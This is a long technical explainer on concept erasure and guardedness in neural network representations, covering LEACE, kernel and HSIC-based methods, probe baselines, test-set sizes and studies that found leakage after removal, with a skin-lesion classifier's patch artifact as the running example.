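In the two-feature example, the formula replaces x2 with x1. The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 for setting x2 to zero. LEACE makes a smaller change because x1 predicts part of x2, and the edit can keep that part without revealing the patch. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the formula is the same for any squared distance used to measure the change, however it weights the different directions.

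### Accurate thresholds despite equal means

Linear guardedness doesn't imply that every linear classifier performs at chance. In the earlier example with four clusters, logistic regression does no better than a constant after the edit, yet a threshold on x1 + x2 classifies three of the four clusters correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. An image far on the wrong side of the threshold lowers accuracy no more than one just past it, whereas log loss keeps rising with distance. The misclassified cluster therefore outweighs the others under log loss but counts as only one error in four.

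Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also defined guardedness in terms of accuracy. Let A_V(Z|X) be the highest expected accuracy in the family and A_V(Z) the highest accuracy without the vectors, which is the majority-class baseline. The accuracy version of V-information is

A_V(Z|X) − A_V(Z)

and an edit ε-guards in this sense if the difference is below ε. For linear classifiers on the four clusters, it is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, although the log-loss version is zero.

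The reverse can happen when one label is rare. Suppose that 10% of photographs have a patch, and that a probe can divide them into two equal groups with patch rates of 2% and 18%. The best guess for every photograph is still "no patch", which is right 90% of the time. Accuracy therefore stays the same despite the leak, but the log loss falls by 0.058 bits.

He and colleagues point out that equal means don't force the AUC to 0.5 either. If a linear score is 0 for every unpatched image, and −1, −1 and 2 for three equally common kinds of patched image, both groups average 0. But with its sign reversed, the score ranks a patched image above an unpatched one two times out of three, an AUC of 2/3.

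Guarding in terms of accuracy limits how much a patch can affect a linear head with two outputs. Suppose the engineer tests on pairs of photographs with and without a pasted patch, so that half have one. If the head calls the patched images benign more often, anyone could use its diagnosis to guess whether there is a patch, and would be right with probability

½ + ½ × (difference between the two benign rates)

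If no linear classifier can exceed 53% accuracy on these pairs, the benign rates can differ by at most 6 percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind. In the four-cluster example, the best threshold is right 75% of the time, so the bound is 50 points, and a head can reach it.

But the limit applies to the most accurate linear classifier, which ordinary training may not find. Logistic regression would score 50% accuracy on the four clusters, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that no linear head could respond to the patch. Finding the most accurate linear classifier in 512 dimensions is computationally hard in general.

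### How a head can recover a guarded artifact

V-information can increase as vectors pass from layer to layer, although mutual information can't. Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message creates information that a limited reader can use. In the four-cluster example, a layer that outputs x1·x2 raises the V-information for linear probes from zero to one bit. The engineer may therefore guard the last convolutional layer against every linear probe and still find that a linear probe detects the patch one layer later.

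Belrose and colleagues respond to this with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits in layer order, each on activations that the earlier edits have already changed. When they scrubbed parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The layers between edits remain nonlinear, so a layer could still detect a concept that linear probes cannot find in its input and use it before the next edit.

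Even a head without hidden layers ends with a nonlinear step that turns its scores into a decision. Ravfogel and colleagues studied whether that decision can reveal an artifact that the edit has guarded.

They proved that a two-class linear head can't reveal more about the patch than the edit allows, provided that the edit guards against the family of classifiers that draw a flat boundary and give only two probabilities, δ on one side and 1 − δ on the other. The head's output shows which side of its own boundary a vector is on, so anyone who predicts the patch from that output is using a classifier in this family.

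The usual guarantee against logistic regression doesn't prevent a classifier's output from revealing the artifact. Suppose a head classifies an image as benign if x1 + x2 is greater than 1 and malignant otherwise. In the four-cluster example, every image it classifies as benign has the patch. The diagnosis therefore reveals 0.31 bits about the patch, even though logistic regression can't extract any information about it from the vectors.

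**Four classes.** With four classes, the whole artifact can leak, because the head can assign each quadrant to its own class. It does so if the classes have the scores

α(x1 + x2), α(−x1 + x2), α(−x1 − x2), α(x1 − x2)

where α is a positive number. An image at (1, 1) gets the scores 2α, 0, −2α and 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, which gives the class for that quadrant a probability of 78% if α is 1 and 99.5% if α is 3.

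The scores are linear, so each still has the same average with and without a patch. The leak arises when the head exponentiates the scores or picks the highest. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a similar head exists whenever a set of flat boundaries through the origin divides the space into regions that each contain only patched or only unpatched images. A classifier that distinguishes several kinds of lesion is more exposed to this leak than one that outputs only benign or malignant.

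They tested the construction on short biographies labeled by gender and profession, with each biography represented by its BERT vector. To remove gender, they used RLACE, which learns a projection by training it against a linear probe. They then jointly trained two linear classifiers, one that assigned each biography to one of K classes and another that predicted gender from the class alone. The classes were therefore learned only to convey gender. During training, the second classifier received the first one's probabilities, because picking a single class has no useful gradient. In the test, it received only the class.

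With 4 to 8 classes, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender. With two classes, it recovered some, but less than the unedited vectors contained. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this leak to RLACE's projection not generalizing perfectly, though thresholds can also leak when the means are equal. Ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish two professions leaked much less. So the experiment shows that a head can recover gender from these guarded vectors, but not that a head trained for another purpose usually will.

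Another experiment on biographies suggests that the effect of retraining the head after an edit should be checked separately. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between how well a classifier head recognized men's and women's professions, averaged across professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the head on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158.

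### From the fitting images to new ones

LEACE makes the averages equal on the images used to fit it. The averages of new images will differ slightly, and across 512 dimensions these differences can add up to a useful signal.

Suppose that the vectors with and without a patch are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. Let D be the distance between their averages in standard deviations, measured after whitening the vectors within each group. If the engineer fits LEACE on n₁ patched and n₀ unpatched images and knows the covariance matrix exactly, the distance that remains on new images is about

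DE/√(D² + E²), where E² = 511(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

E measures the error in the estimated difference, which comes from the 511 directions perpendicular to the true difference. If D is 4 and the groups are equally common, the best linear probe is 97.7% accurate before the edit. After an edit fitted on 1,000 images of each kind, the best linear probe would still be about 69% accurate on new images. With 7,500 of each kind, it would be about 57% accurate.

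So an engineer who uses LEACE still has to run a linear attack on images from new patients. In practice the covariance matrix is also always uncertain, which may make the leak larger. To find the leak, the attack needs enough images that were not used to fit the edit.

Xu and colleagues derived a general limit on the difference between V-information in a sample and in the whole population. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the two differ by no more than

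4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

N is the number of images, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the family can fit random noise. B is the largest absolute value of any log probability the predictors assign. If they never assign a label a probability below 1%, B is 4.6 in natural logarithms. With 15,400 images and 95% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.29 bits. Reducing that term to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million images, even if R were zero.

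This limit has to hold for any distribution of images, so the actual error may be much smaller. But the limit is far too loose to certify an edit of the skin classifier. A held-out attack can't replace it, because an attack gives a lower bound on V-information and a certificate needs an upper bound. Ravfogel and colleagues call the condition on a finite dataset "empirical guardedness" and leave its precise guarantees to future research.

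### Guarding in a kernel's feature space

Kernels offer a way to extend linear guardedness to nonlinear probes. A kernel probe is a linear probe on a longer list of features, φ(x), which it never has to write out. It needs only dot products between such lists, and the kernel supplies them: k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). For two features, the quadratic kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to the list

1, √2·x1, √2·x2, x1², x2², √2·x1·x2

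The last entry identifies the patch in the four-cluster example, so a probe with this kernel detects what logistic regression missed.

The theorem about equal means also applies to φ(x). If the average of φ(x) is the same with and without a patch, no probe that is linear in these features can beat a constant. But a different kernel has different features, and a probe that uses them may still detect the patch. Suppose that x1, x2 and x3 are independent, that each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that a patch is present exactly when their product is positive. Then each variable, and each product of two variables, has the same average with and without a patch. Erasure with a quadratic kernel therefore removes nothing, although a probe with a cubic kernel can detect every patch because its features include x1·x2·x3.

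Editing in kernel space also creates a practical problem. The head expects a vector of 512 numbers, but usually no such vector has exactly the features in the projected φ(x). In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) trained a network to find a vector x′ whose features φ(x′) are close to the projected ones. They also approximated φ with 1,024 numbers, because the time for the exact computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples. The vectors that reach the head therefore satisfy the condition only approximately, even for the chosen kernel. The protection did not carry over to other kernels, or to the same kernel with different settings, which they attribute to the change in features.

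### Testing for full independence

A characteristic kernel can distinguish any two distributions, because the averages of its features φ are equal only when the distributions are equal, as *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (2026) explains. *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes* (2014) gives the Gaussian (RBF) and Laplace kernels as examples. Both are characteristic at any bandwidth, which sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, but a linear kernel is not characteristic.

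Linear erasure with a Gaussian kernel does not necessarily guard against every probe. Projection makes the averages of the projected features equal, but independence requires equal averages of φ(x′) for the vectors x′ that the head receives. Akbari and colleagues make the related point that a probe can find nonlinear patterns among the projected features. Linear erasure in the feature space would give independence only if the features were approximately normally distributed.

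To aim at independence directly, one needs a measure of how far the edited vectors are from it. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) takes the covariance between every feature of the vector and every feature of the label, and adds up the squares. With linear kernels, it is the sum of the squared entries of Σ_XZ, the matrix of covariances that LEACE brings to zero. For a yes-or-no label coded as 1 and 0, with a linear kernel for the label, it is

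HSIC = [p(1 − p)]² × ‖average φ(x) with a patch − average φ(x) without one‖²

The squared distance can be computed from the kernel alone. It is the average similarity between pairs of patched images, plus the average similarity between pairs of unpatched images, minus twice the average similarity between patched and unpatched images. For the four clusters after the edit, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/4) gives a similarity of 1 for images in the same cluster, 0.368 for images in adjacent clusters, and 0.135 for images in opposite clusters. The squared distance is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40, and HSIC is 0.40/16 = 0.025. With a linear kernel on the vectors, HSIC is zero.

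*A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (Gretton, 2015) proves that HSIC is zero only under independence if both kernels are characteristic and meet some technical conditions. One characteristic kernel isn't enough in general. Gretton's counterexample uses points spread evenly around a circle, with a characteristic kernel for the horizontal position and a linear one for the vertical. At each horizontal position, the vertical position averages zero, so HSIC is zero even though the two depend on each other. A yes-or-no label avoids this problem because its average determines its whole distribution. To remove the size of a patch, an engineer would need a characteristic kernel for the size as well.

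HSIC is also easier to estimate than mutual information. The engineer computes a matrix K of similarities between the vectors and a matrix L of similarities between the labels, and the estimate is

trace(KHLH)/n²

where H is the matrix that subtracts averages and n is the number of images. For a fixed kernel with bounded values, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, according to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024).

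Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, trains a network to transform the vectors so that their HSIC with the artifact falls while their HSIC with the main task's label stays high. Further terms in the training objective preserve information in the original vectors, which is useful when there are no task labels. Because the kernel applies to the network's output, no single formula like LEACE's gives the best transformation. The method therefore alternates between training a network and rearranging its output to make the task information easier to find. Training may stop before HSIC with the artifact reaches zero, and the engineer can measure HSIC only on a sample.

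A characteristic kernel detects any dependence given unlimited data, but with a finite sample, choosing its bandwidth is in practice also choosing a probe family. Widening the kernel in the four-cluster example to exp(−‖x − y‖²/100) reduces the squared distance from 0.40 to 0.0015, which noise could easily hide. With a very narrow kernel, each photograph resembles only itself, so the estimate gives little information about the patch. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that the method must assume a smooth relation between vectors and artifact. Without a limit on how jagged the functions may be, some function would appear to relate the variables in any finite sample, even if they were independent.

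Belrose and colleagues suspect that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe while preserving the rest of the representation. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it would be at least as hard as decrypting it.

### What a guardedness claim has to specify

If an engineer reports only that the patch is gone, readers can't tell which probes fail to detect it. A guardedness claim has to name the family of probes, the loss, the tolerance and the images, for example "within 0.01 bits of log loss against linear predictors, on benign photographs". A hospital whose classifier uses VGG16's head can then see that the head is outside the named family, because it has nonlinear layers. The definition of guardedness gives no reason to prefer linear predictors, MLPs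 or a Gaussian kernel, so the engineer still has to choose the family and defend the choice.

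## What probe score counts as no residual information

Guardedness compares a probe with the best prediction that ignores the vectors. When half of the images have a patch, that prediction is right 50% of the time, but 50% is often the wrong baseline for judging whether the patch is gone. A probe may score well above 50% because the vectors still contain the diagnosis, which predicts the patch, or because even a network that never saw a patch in training responds to bright colours. A score near 50% may come from a small test set or a badly trained probe rather than from removing the patch.

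### When the diagnosis predicts the patch

In ISIC no malignant image has a patch, so the engineer has probed benign images only. Suppose a second archive has equal numbers of benign and malignant images, with patches in 80% of the benign ones and 20% of the malignant ones. Half of all its images have a patch, so the majority-class baseline is 50%. But anyone who knows the diagnosis can guess "patch" for every benign lesion and "no patch" for every malignant one, and be right 80% of the time. If the edit leaves the diagnosis in the vectors, as it is supposed to, a probe can score 80% even when no trace of the patch itself remains.

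The baselines for the other measures shift too. Knowing the diagnosis lowers the uncertainty about the patch from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so a log loss of 0.72 bits now indicates no residual information. For AUC, He and colleagues derived a general formula. If β is the share of benign lesions among patched images minus the share among unpatched ones, the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of ½ + |β|/2. Here β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the AUC is 0.8.

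Requiring a probe score of 50% means requiring vectors that are independent of the patch, which limits the diagnosis to at most 70% accuracy. Any diagnosis computed from such vectors is also independent of the patch, so the head must call the same share b of patched and unpatched images benign. But 80% of the patched images and 20% of the unpatched ones are benign, so the head's error rate is at least |b − 0.8| on patched images and |b − 0.2| on unpatched ones. Whatever b is, these two error rates average at least 30%.

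Independence doesn't even hide the patch from someone who knows the diagnosis. Let s be any score computed from the vectors, and suppose that within each class it has the same distribution with and without a patch. Then

P(s | patch) − P(s | no patch) = (0.8 − 0.2) × [P(s | benign) − P(s | malignant)]

If the vectors are independent of the patch, the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too and s contains no information about the diagnosis. Vectors that are independent of the patch across the archive but still help with the diagnosis must therefore contain some information about the patch within at least one class. He and colleagues proved this, and also proved a linear version, which states that when the diagnosis and the artifact are correlated, no edit can guard against linear probes both overall and within each class while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis.

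A more sensible goal is for the vectors to reveal nothing about the patch beyond what the diagnosis already reveals.

### Probing beyond the diagnosis

The engineer can balance the data for the probe. With 1,000 images of each class, the second archive has 800 benign images with a patch and 200 without, and 200 malignant images with a patch and 800 without. Keeping 200 of each of the four kinds discards 1,200 images, but it makes the diagnosis useless for predicting patches, so a score of 50% again counts as no residual information. Both the training and test images need balancing. A probe trained on the unbalanced archive may learn to rely on the diagnosis and then fail on a balanced test set, which would be little evidence that the network had lost the patch information.

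Balancing can still hide a leak. He et al. give the example of a feature that is 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no labels is "yes". If the labels are "benign" and "patch", this feature is useless for predicting the patch on its own, but together with the diagnosis it always reveals whether the patch is present.

Separate probes for benign and malignant images would detect this leak. Their accuracy can be misleading, though, because a probe that ignores the vectors can score 80% within each class of the second archive. Such a probe would score 50% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of patched and unpatched images correctly identified, and 50% on AUC.

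The third option is to give the probe the diagnosis as an extra input. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, describes this method, which dates from 2021 and is called conditional probing. It trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline together with the representation, and subtracts:

score with representation and baseline − score with baseline alone

Subtracting the baseline's score from the score of the representation by itself can badly understate what the representation adds. In Hewitt's example, a baseline that knows each word but not its context gets 75% of the part-of-speech tags in a sentence right. A made-up representation encodes only the tags that the baseline misses, so it gets 25% right by itself. Subtraction gives −50 points. A probe with both inputs gets every tag right, so conditional probing gives +25 points.

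For the patch, the baseline is a prediction from the diagnosis alone. If adding the edited vectors lowers the held-out log loss from 0.72 to 0.60 bits, the vectors contain at least 0.12 bits of information about the patch beyond the diagnosis. Accuracy might not change, because the best guess for every image could stay the same.

A linear probe that receives the diagnosis as an extra input still weights the vector the same way for both classes, so it would miss the feature that combines diagnosis and patch. Two separate linear probes, one for each class, would detect it perfectly.

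### Leakage within each diagnosis

He and colleagues tested removal on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The diagnosis alone therefore predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886.

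They took vectors from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and edited them with LEACE and with their own variant, task-conditional LEACE. LEACE makes the average vector for all X-rays with a tube equal to the average for all X-rays without one, and the variant does this separately within each diagnosis. For the tube, the table gives the AUC of a logistic regression or an MLP, whichever did better on separate validation data.

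| Target of the probe | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vectors alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax (linear probe) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, the attack on the vectors alone scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis. Yet within each diagnosis the attacker reaches 0.771, well above the 0.578 that He and colleagues set as the limit of what noise could explain, so the vectors do reveal something the diagnosis doesn't. An engineer who only compared the overall score with the diagnosis baseline would miss this, because a score above that baseline proves that the vectors reveal extra information, but a score below it doesn't rule it out.

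The overall score falls so far because LEACE equalizes the averages of X-rays with and without a tube, and pneumothorax is much more common in those with one. To do so, LEACE has to shift X-rays with a tube towards "no pneumothorax". This makes treated cases of pneumothorax harder for a linear probe to recognize than untreated ones. It also disrupts comparisons between patients with different diagnoses, which make up most of the overall AUC. Comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis are affected less.

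The overall score is also a misleading way to compare the two edits. Task-conditional LEACE leaves about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as the other edit does, and it reduces a linear probe's accuracy on the diagnosis far less. Yet its overall score is higher, at 0.857 against 0.804, which makes it look as if it removes less information about the tube.

The correction matters little when correlations are weaker. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where most pairs are weakly correlated. After LEACE, the average AUC within task classes ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across networks. The overall AUC averaged only about 0.003 higher, though the difference grew with the correlation.

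Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found leakage within classes on four other datasets. They measured it by doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting 100%, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They compared only edits that kept an ordinary linear probe below 10 on this scale, then trained a separate linear probe for each class of the main task.

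| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove | Unedited | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water bird | Land or water background | 85.71 | 72.35 |
| Bias in Bios | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 98.62 | 95.09 |
| Dial Mention | Whether a tweet mentioned another user | Dialect | 61.78 | 38.13 |
| Jigsaw | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of gender or sexual orientation | 51.88 | 33.37 |

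On the biographies, 95.09 means a balanced accuracy of 97.5%, so a linear probe could still identify gender almost every time among surgeons alone or nurses alone. The other three datasets had balanced test sets, with no correlation between task and concept. But the two labels matched in 90% to 95% of their training examples, so balancing the test set alone didn't expose the leak.

### When the removal follows a correlated feature

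When an artifact is correlated with the task, the correlation can cause errors in removing the artifact as well as in testing whether it is gone. Most removal methods use a probe to find the artifact, and Kumar and colleagues examined the damage done when that probe gives weight to task features.

Suppose one feature is +1 for benign lesions and −1 for malignant ones, and another is +1 with a patch and −1 without. A head that uses only the lesion feature gives the same score with or without a patch. Now suppose the probe's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Projecting out v changes the lesion feature of a benign image from 1 to 0.16 with a patch and to 1.12 without one, so the same head's score now depends on the patch.

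Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in trained classifiers. They first trained classifiers only on examples with the same artifact label, so the classifiers did not use the artifact and an edit to remove it should not change their predictions. They then ran INLP on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the task label and the artifact label match.

In one dataset, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the artifact was the sentence's length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50%, and did so faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the artifact, accuracy fell to the level of guessing at every κ except 0.5, where the labels are uncorrelated. A common rule is to stop INLP as soon as the task accuracy drops, but this didn't solve the problem. At that point, with κ at 0.8, changing the sentence's length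 altered the number-word classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP was applied.

He and colleagues found that an edit can even add information about the artifact. They tested a method that takes each X-ray with a tube and subtracts the overall average difference between X-rays with and without one. Much of this difference comes from the diagnosis, so subtracting it overcorrects and pushes X-rays with a tube away from others with the same diagnosis. Within diagnoses, an MLP's AUC for the tube was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited vectors, depending on the network.

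Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to make a probe fail while training the probe to detect the artifact. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy leveled off near κ instead of falling to 50%. Even a perfect edit would leave it there, because the task features predict the artifact that well. But an accuracy of κ doesn't prove that the edit was perfect. In the second archive, κ is 80% if "benign" is matched with "patch". A probe could also score 80% on vectors that contained only a copy of the patch label that was correct 80% of the time.

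Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a check on the classifier itself, using the images that break the correlation. Here these are benign lesions without a patch and malignant ones with a patch. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − accuracy of the edited classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier|

where both accuracies are for these images only. If the clean classifier gets 90% of them right and the edited one 60%, the score is 0.33. They also recommend applying the removal method to a clean classifier first. If the method makes that classifier depend on the artifact, the engineer shouldn't trust it on the real one.

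### Untrained and retrained networks

Even after correcting for the diagnosis, the probe score that counts as no residual information isn't always 50%. A coloured patch is large and bright, so a network with random weights would probably pass on enough colour for a probe to detect it. Mendelson and Belinkov's linear probe, for example, detected artifacts better than chance even in BERT with random weights.

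Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score can come from the images and the architecture alone. If the edited network scores no higher, the edit may have undone whatever training added. But the untrained score isn't a safe level of residual information, because a head can respond to a patch signal even if training didn't create it.

A closer reference is a network trained in the same way but without the target. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to make a trained network forget some of its data, treat such a network as the ideal result. In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, leaving out one class. They then trained probes to tell images of the missing class from all others. A linear probe scored 83.3% and an MLP probe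 86.7%. Features that separate the other nine classes evidently separate the tenth as well.

Probes scored about 50% on every network, including the retrained one, when the removed images were chosen at random instead of by class. Such images have nothing in common for a probe to detect.

*Erased, but Not Gone* reports a much lower figure of 45.1% for a retrained network on the same dataset, compared with 98.2% for the original network. The two studies gave their probes different tasks. Yu and colleagues used a yes-or-no probe and scored it on images of both kinds, so guessing would give about 50%. *Erased, but Not Gone* used a linear probe that chose among all ten classes, and scored it only on images of the forgotten class, airplanes. Guessing would give about 10%, so 45.1% is also far above chance.

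The results are closer than they look. If the ten-way probe never labeled another image an airplane, it would correctly classify 45.1% of the airplanes and 100% of the other images on the yes-or-no question, a balanced accuracy of about 73%. The remaining gap could come from the ten-way probe having to fit nine other classes, or from differences in how the studies trained their networks and probes. An engineer therefore can't use either number as the score for no residual information and has to run the same probe on the reference network.

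Yu and colleagues subtract the retrained network's probe score from the edited network's. They tested Boundary Unlearning, which makes a classifier forget a class by shifting its decision boundary. The edited classifier no longer got any images of the forgotten class right, but on COVID-19 X-rays a linear probe scored 94.6% on it, compared with 78.0% on the retrained network. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 88.1% and 83.3%. With an MLP probe, the CIFAR-10 scores were almost equal, at 87.1% and 86.7%, so the comparison depends on the probe even when the reference is right.

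A probe score below the reference is no better than one that matches it. On the COVID-19 X-rays, another method lowered the linear probe's score to 67.4%, but it destroyed useful features along with the forgotten ones. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes was only 34.3%, compared with 92.8% for the retrained network.

An equal score also doesn't mean that the edited network matches the reference. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, probe accuracy was 46.0% on a network edited with a method called SCRUB and 45.1% on the retrained network. But SCRUB's vectors for the forgotten class had a similarity of only 0.517 to those of retrained networks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Ten retrained networks with different random seeds averaged 0.800 with each other. Measuring how much the reference itself varies requires several seeds.

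For an artifact such as patches in skin images, the reference would be a classifier trained on images without patches, or on images where patches are equally common in both classes. Probing it for patches shows how detectable they are in a network when they didn't help predict the class during training. If probe accuracy is 83% on the reference and 84% on the edited classifier, the edit has removed about as much patch information as retraining would have.

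But the comparison is useless for a classifier like the one from Nauta and colleagues, who trained only the final layers. Retraining those layers leaves the 512 numbers unchanged, so the reference would get the same probe score as the unedited classifier, and an edit that did nothing would pass.

Matching a retrained network's probe score is also less reassuring for an artifact than for a forgotten class. The retrained network's head never learned to associate patches with benign lesions. If the engineer edits the vectors but keeps the old head, that head still has the weights it learned from the correlation, so the same amount of residual information could be harmless in the retrained classifier and still change diagnoses in the edited one.

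### How many test images a null result needs

Even with the right baseline, a probe's measured accuracy varies by chance because the test set is finite. If the probe's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on n independent images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 balanced images and a true accuracy of 50%, this is 2.5 percentage points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the probe must therefore score above 54.1% to count as better than chance. A probe with a true accuracy of 52% would score that high only about one time in five.

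To detect a true accuracy of a with 80% power, meaning four times out of five, the number of images must be about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a)))/(a − 0.5)]²

| True accuracy | Balanced test images needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 150 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,500 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of images needed. The usual test split, a fifth of ISIC's benign images, contains 3,860, which would be just about enough to detect a two-point leak if every image were independent. Photographs of the same patient are not independent, because the probe tends to get them all right or all wrong. He et al. allowed for this by resampling whole patients when they computed confidence intervals.

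Removing the effect of the diagnosis makes the shortage of images worse. Balancing the second archive discards 60% of its images. In the X-ray study, each test set had about 3,850 images, but only 34 showed a tube without a pneumothorax. He and colleagues estimated the noise with a permutation test, which repeats the attack with the labels shuffled. To count as a leak, the AUC within diagnoses had to exceed 0.578 on the X-rays, compared with 0.523 on the much larger CelebA. An AUC of 0.56 would therefore have been a clear leak on CelebA but a null result on the X-rays.

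A failed attack is therefore more informative when reported with an upper limit on the attacker's accuracy. If the attacker gets 50% of 400 images right, its true accuracy could be as high as about 54%. This limit applies only to that trained attacker, and a better one could exceed it.

### Choosing the attacker on separate images

An engineer who wants a strong attack will try many probes and settings. Suppose 20 of them are no better than guessing and make independent errors on the same 400 balanced images. The best will score 54.7% on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes the 54.1% mark. Reporting the best test score would therefore often make a perfect edit look incomplete. The temptation to report a weak probe may be stronger, since an engineer who hopes for a null result can always find a probe that detects nothing.

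Choosing the probe on a separate selection set and testing only the chosen probe avoids both problems. He and colleagues used images from one group of patients to fit the edit, a second group to train the attackers, a third to choose the attacker, and a fourth to compute the final score. Because the attackers were trained on different patients from the edit, they could also exploit errors that the edit makes only on patients it wasn't fitted on.

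If the selection set is too small to identify the better attacker, even a sound selection procedure can underestimate a leak. In the X-ray study, the set contained only one to nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to compare attackers within each diagnosis, so He and colleagues chose by overall AUC. For two of the three networks, this sometimes selected logistic regression when the MLP was better. The selected attackers reached AUCs of 0.671 and 0.648 within diagnoses, while the MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

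### Planting a signal that the attacker should find

A large test set gives a precise estimate of a weak probe's low score, but it can't show whether the probe could have detected any remaining information. To check that, the engineer needs a positive control, which is a test with a signal known to be present, such as a planted nonlinear one.

The engineer can take the edited vectors of unpatched images and randomly label each one 1 or 0. The engineer then picks two directions that the edit left in place, along which the images vary independently, and scales each to a standard deviation of 1. Next, the engineer shifts every vector by a distance a along both directions. The two shifts have the same sign if the label is 1 and opposite signs if it is 0, with each combination of signs equally common within its label. The two groups then have equal averages, so logistic regression can't use the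 signal.

The best possible probe multiplies the two coordinates and checks the sign. If the original coordinates are normally distributed, it is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. A shift of 0.59 makes 60% accuracy possible, a shift of 1.05 makes it 75%, and a shift of 1.62 makes it 90%.

The engineer then trains the attacker on the planted labels, using the same number of images and selection procedure as for the real patch, and repeats this with different directions. Suppose the attacker nearly always detects the 90% signal, usually detects the 75% signal, and hardly ever detects the 60% signal. Its failure on the real patch is then fair evidence against a strong signal of this kind, but almost no evidence against a weak one.

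The planted signals also show what to improve. With 400 test images, a probe that had learned the 60% signal would pass the 54.1% mark about 99% of the time. If probes trained on that signal repeatedly score below the mark, the test set is large enough, and the engineer needs more training images or a better probe.

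## What stronger probes found after removal

Planted signals show what an attacker can find. Researchers who tested real edits with new or stronger probes usually found some remaining signal, often after the removal method's own probe had dropped to chance. Most of these studies examined the removal of gender, race or age from text representations, so their results apply to the skin classifier only by analogy.

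### A new probe of the same size

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to read tweets. In one task, the network predicted whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji, and in another, whether it mentioned another user. The aim was for the network's vectors to reveal nothing about the author's race, gender or age. (The race labels were inferred from dialect and location, so they are only a proxy.)

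They used adversarial training, which trains the encoder (the part of the network that produces the vectors) to make a probe called the adversary fail. A gradient-reversal layer between them passes each vector to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back, so training pushes the encoder away from changes that would help the adversary.

The tweets were split evenly between the two labels, and the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%, or chance, and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker from scratch. They gave it the same architecture as the adversary, trained it on the same tweets, and tested it on the same 10,000 development tweets. The table gives accuracies in percent.

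| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversarial training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Main task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 / 64.7 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 / 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 / 72.5 |

In the first row, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0% and the attacker's was 56.0%. The standard error on 10,000 tweets is half a point, so the 7-point gap isn't noise. Both probes could represent exactly the same functions, so capacity doesn't explain the gap either, and training a new probe was enough to expose the leak.

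The attacker did better still, at 59.7%, on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training, so the encoder hid race less well on new tweets. But overfitting isn't the main explanation for the leak, because race also leaked from the tweets used in that training. When Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%, accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3% across the four experiments.

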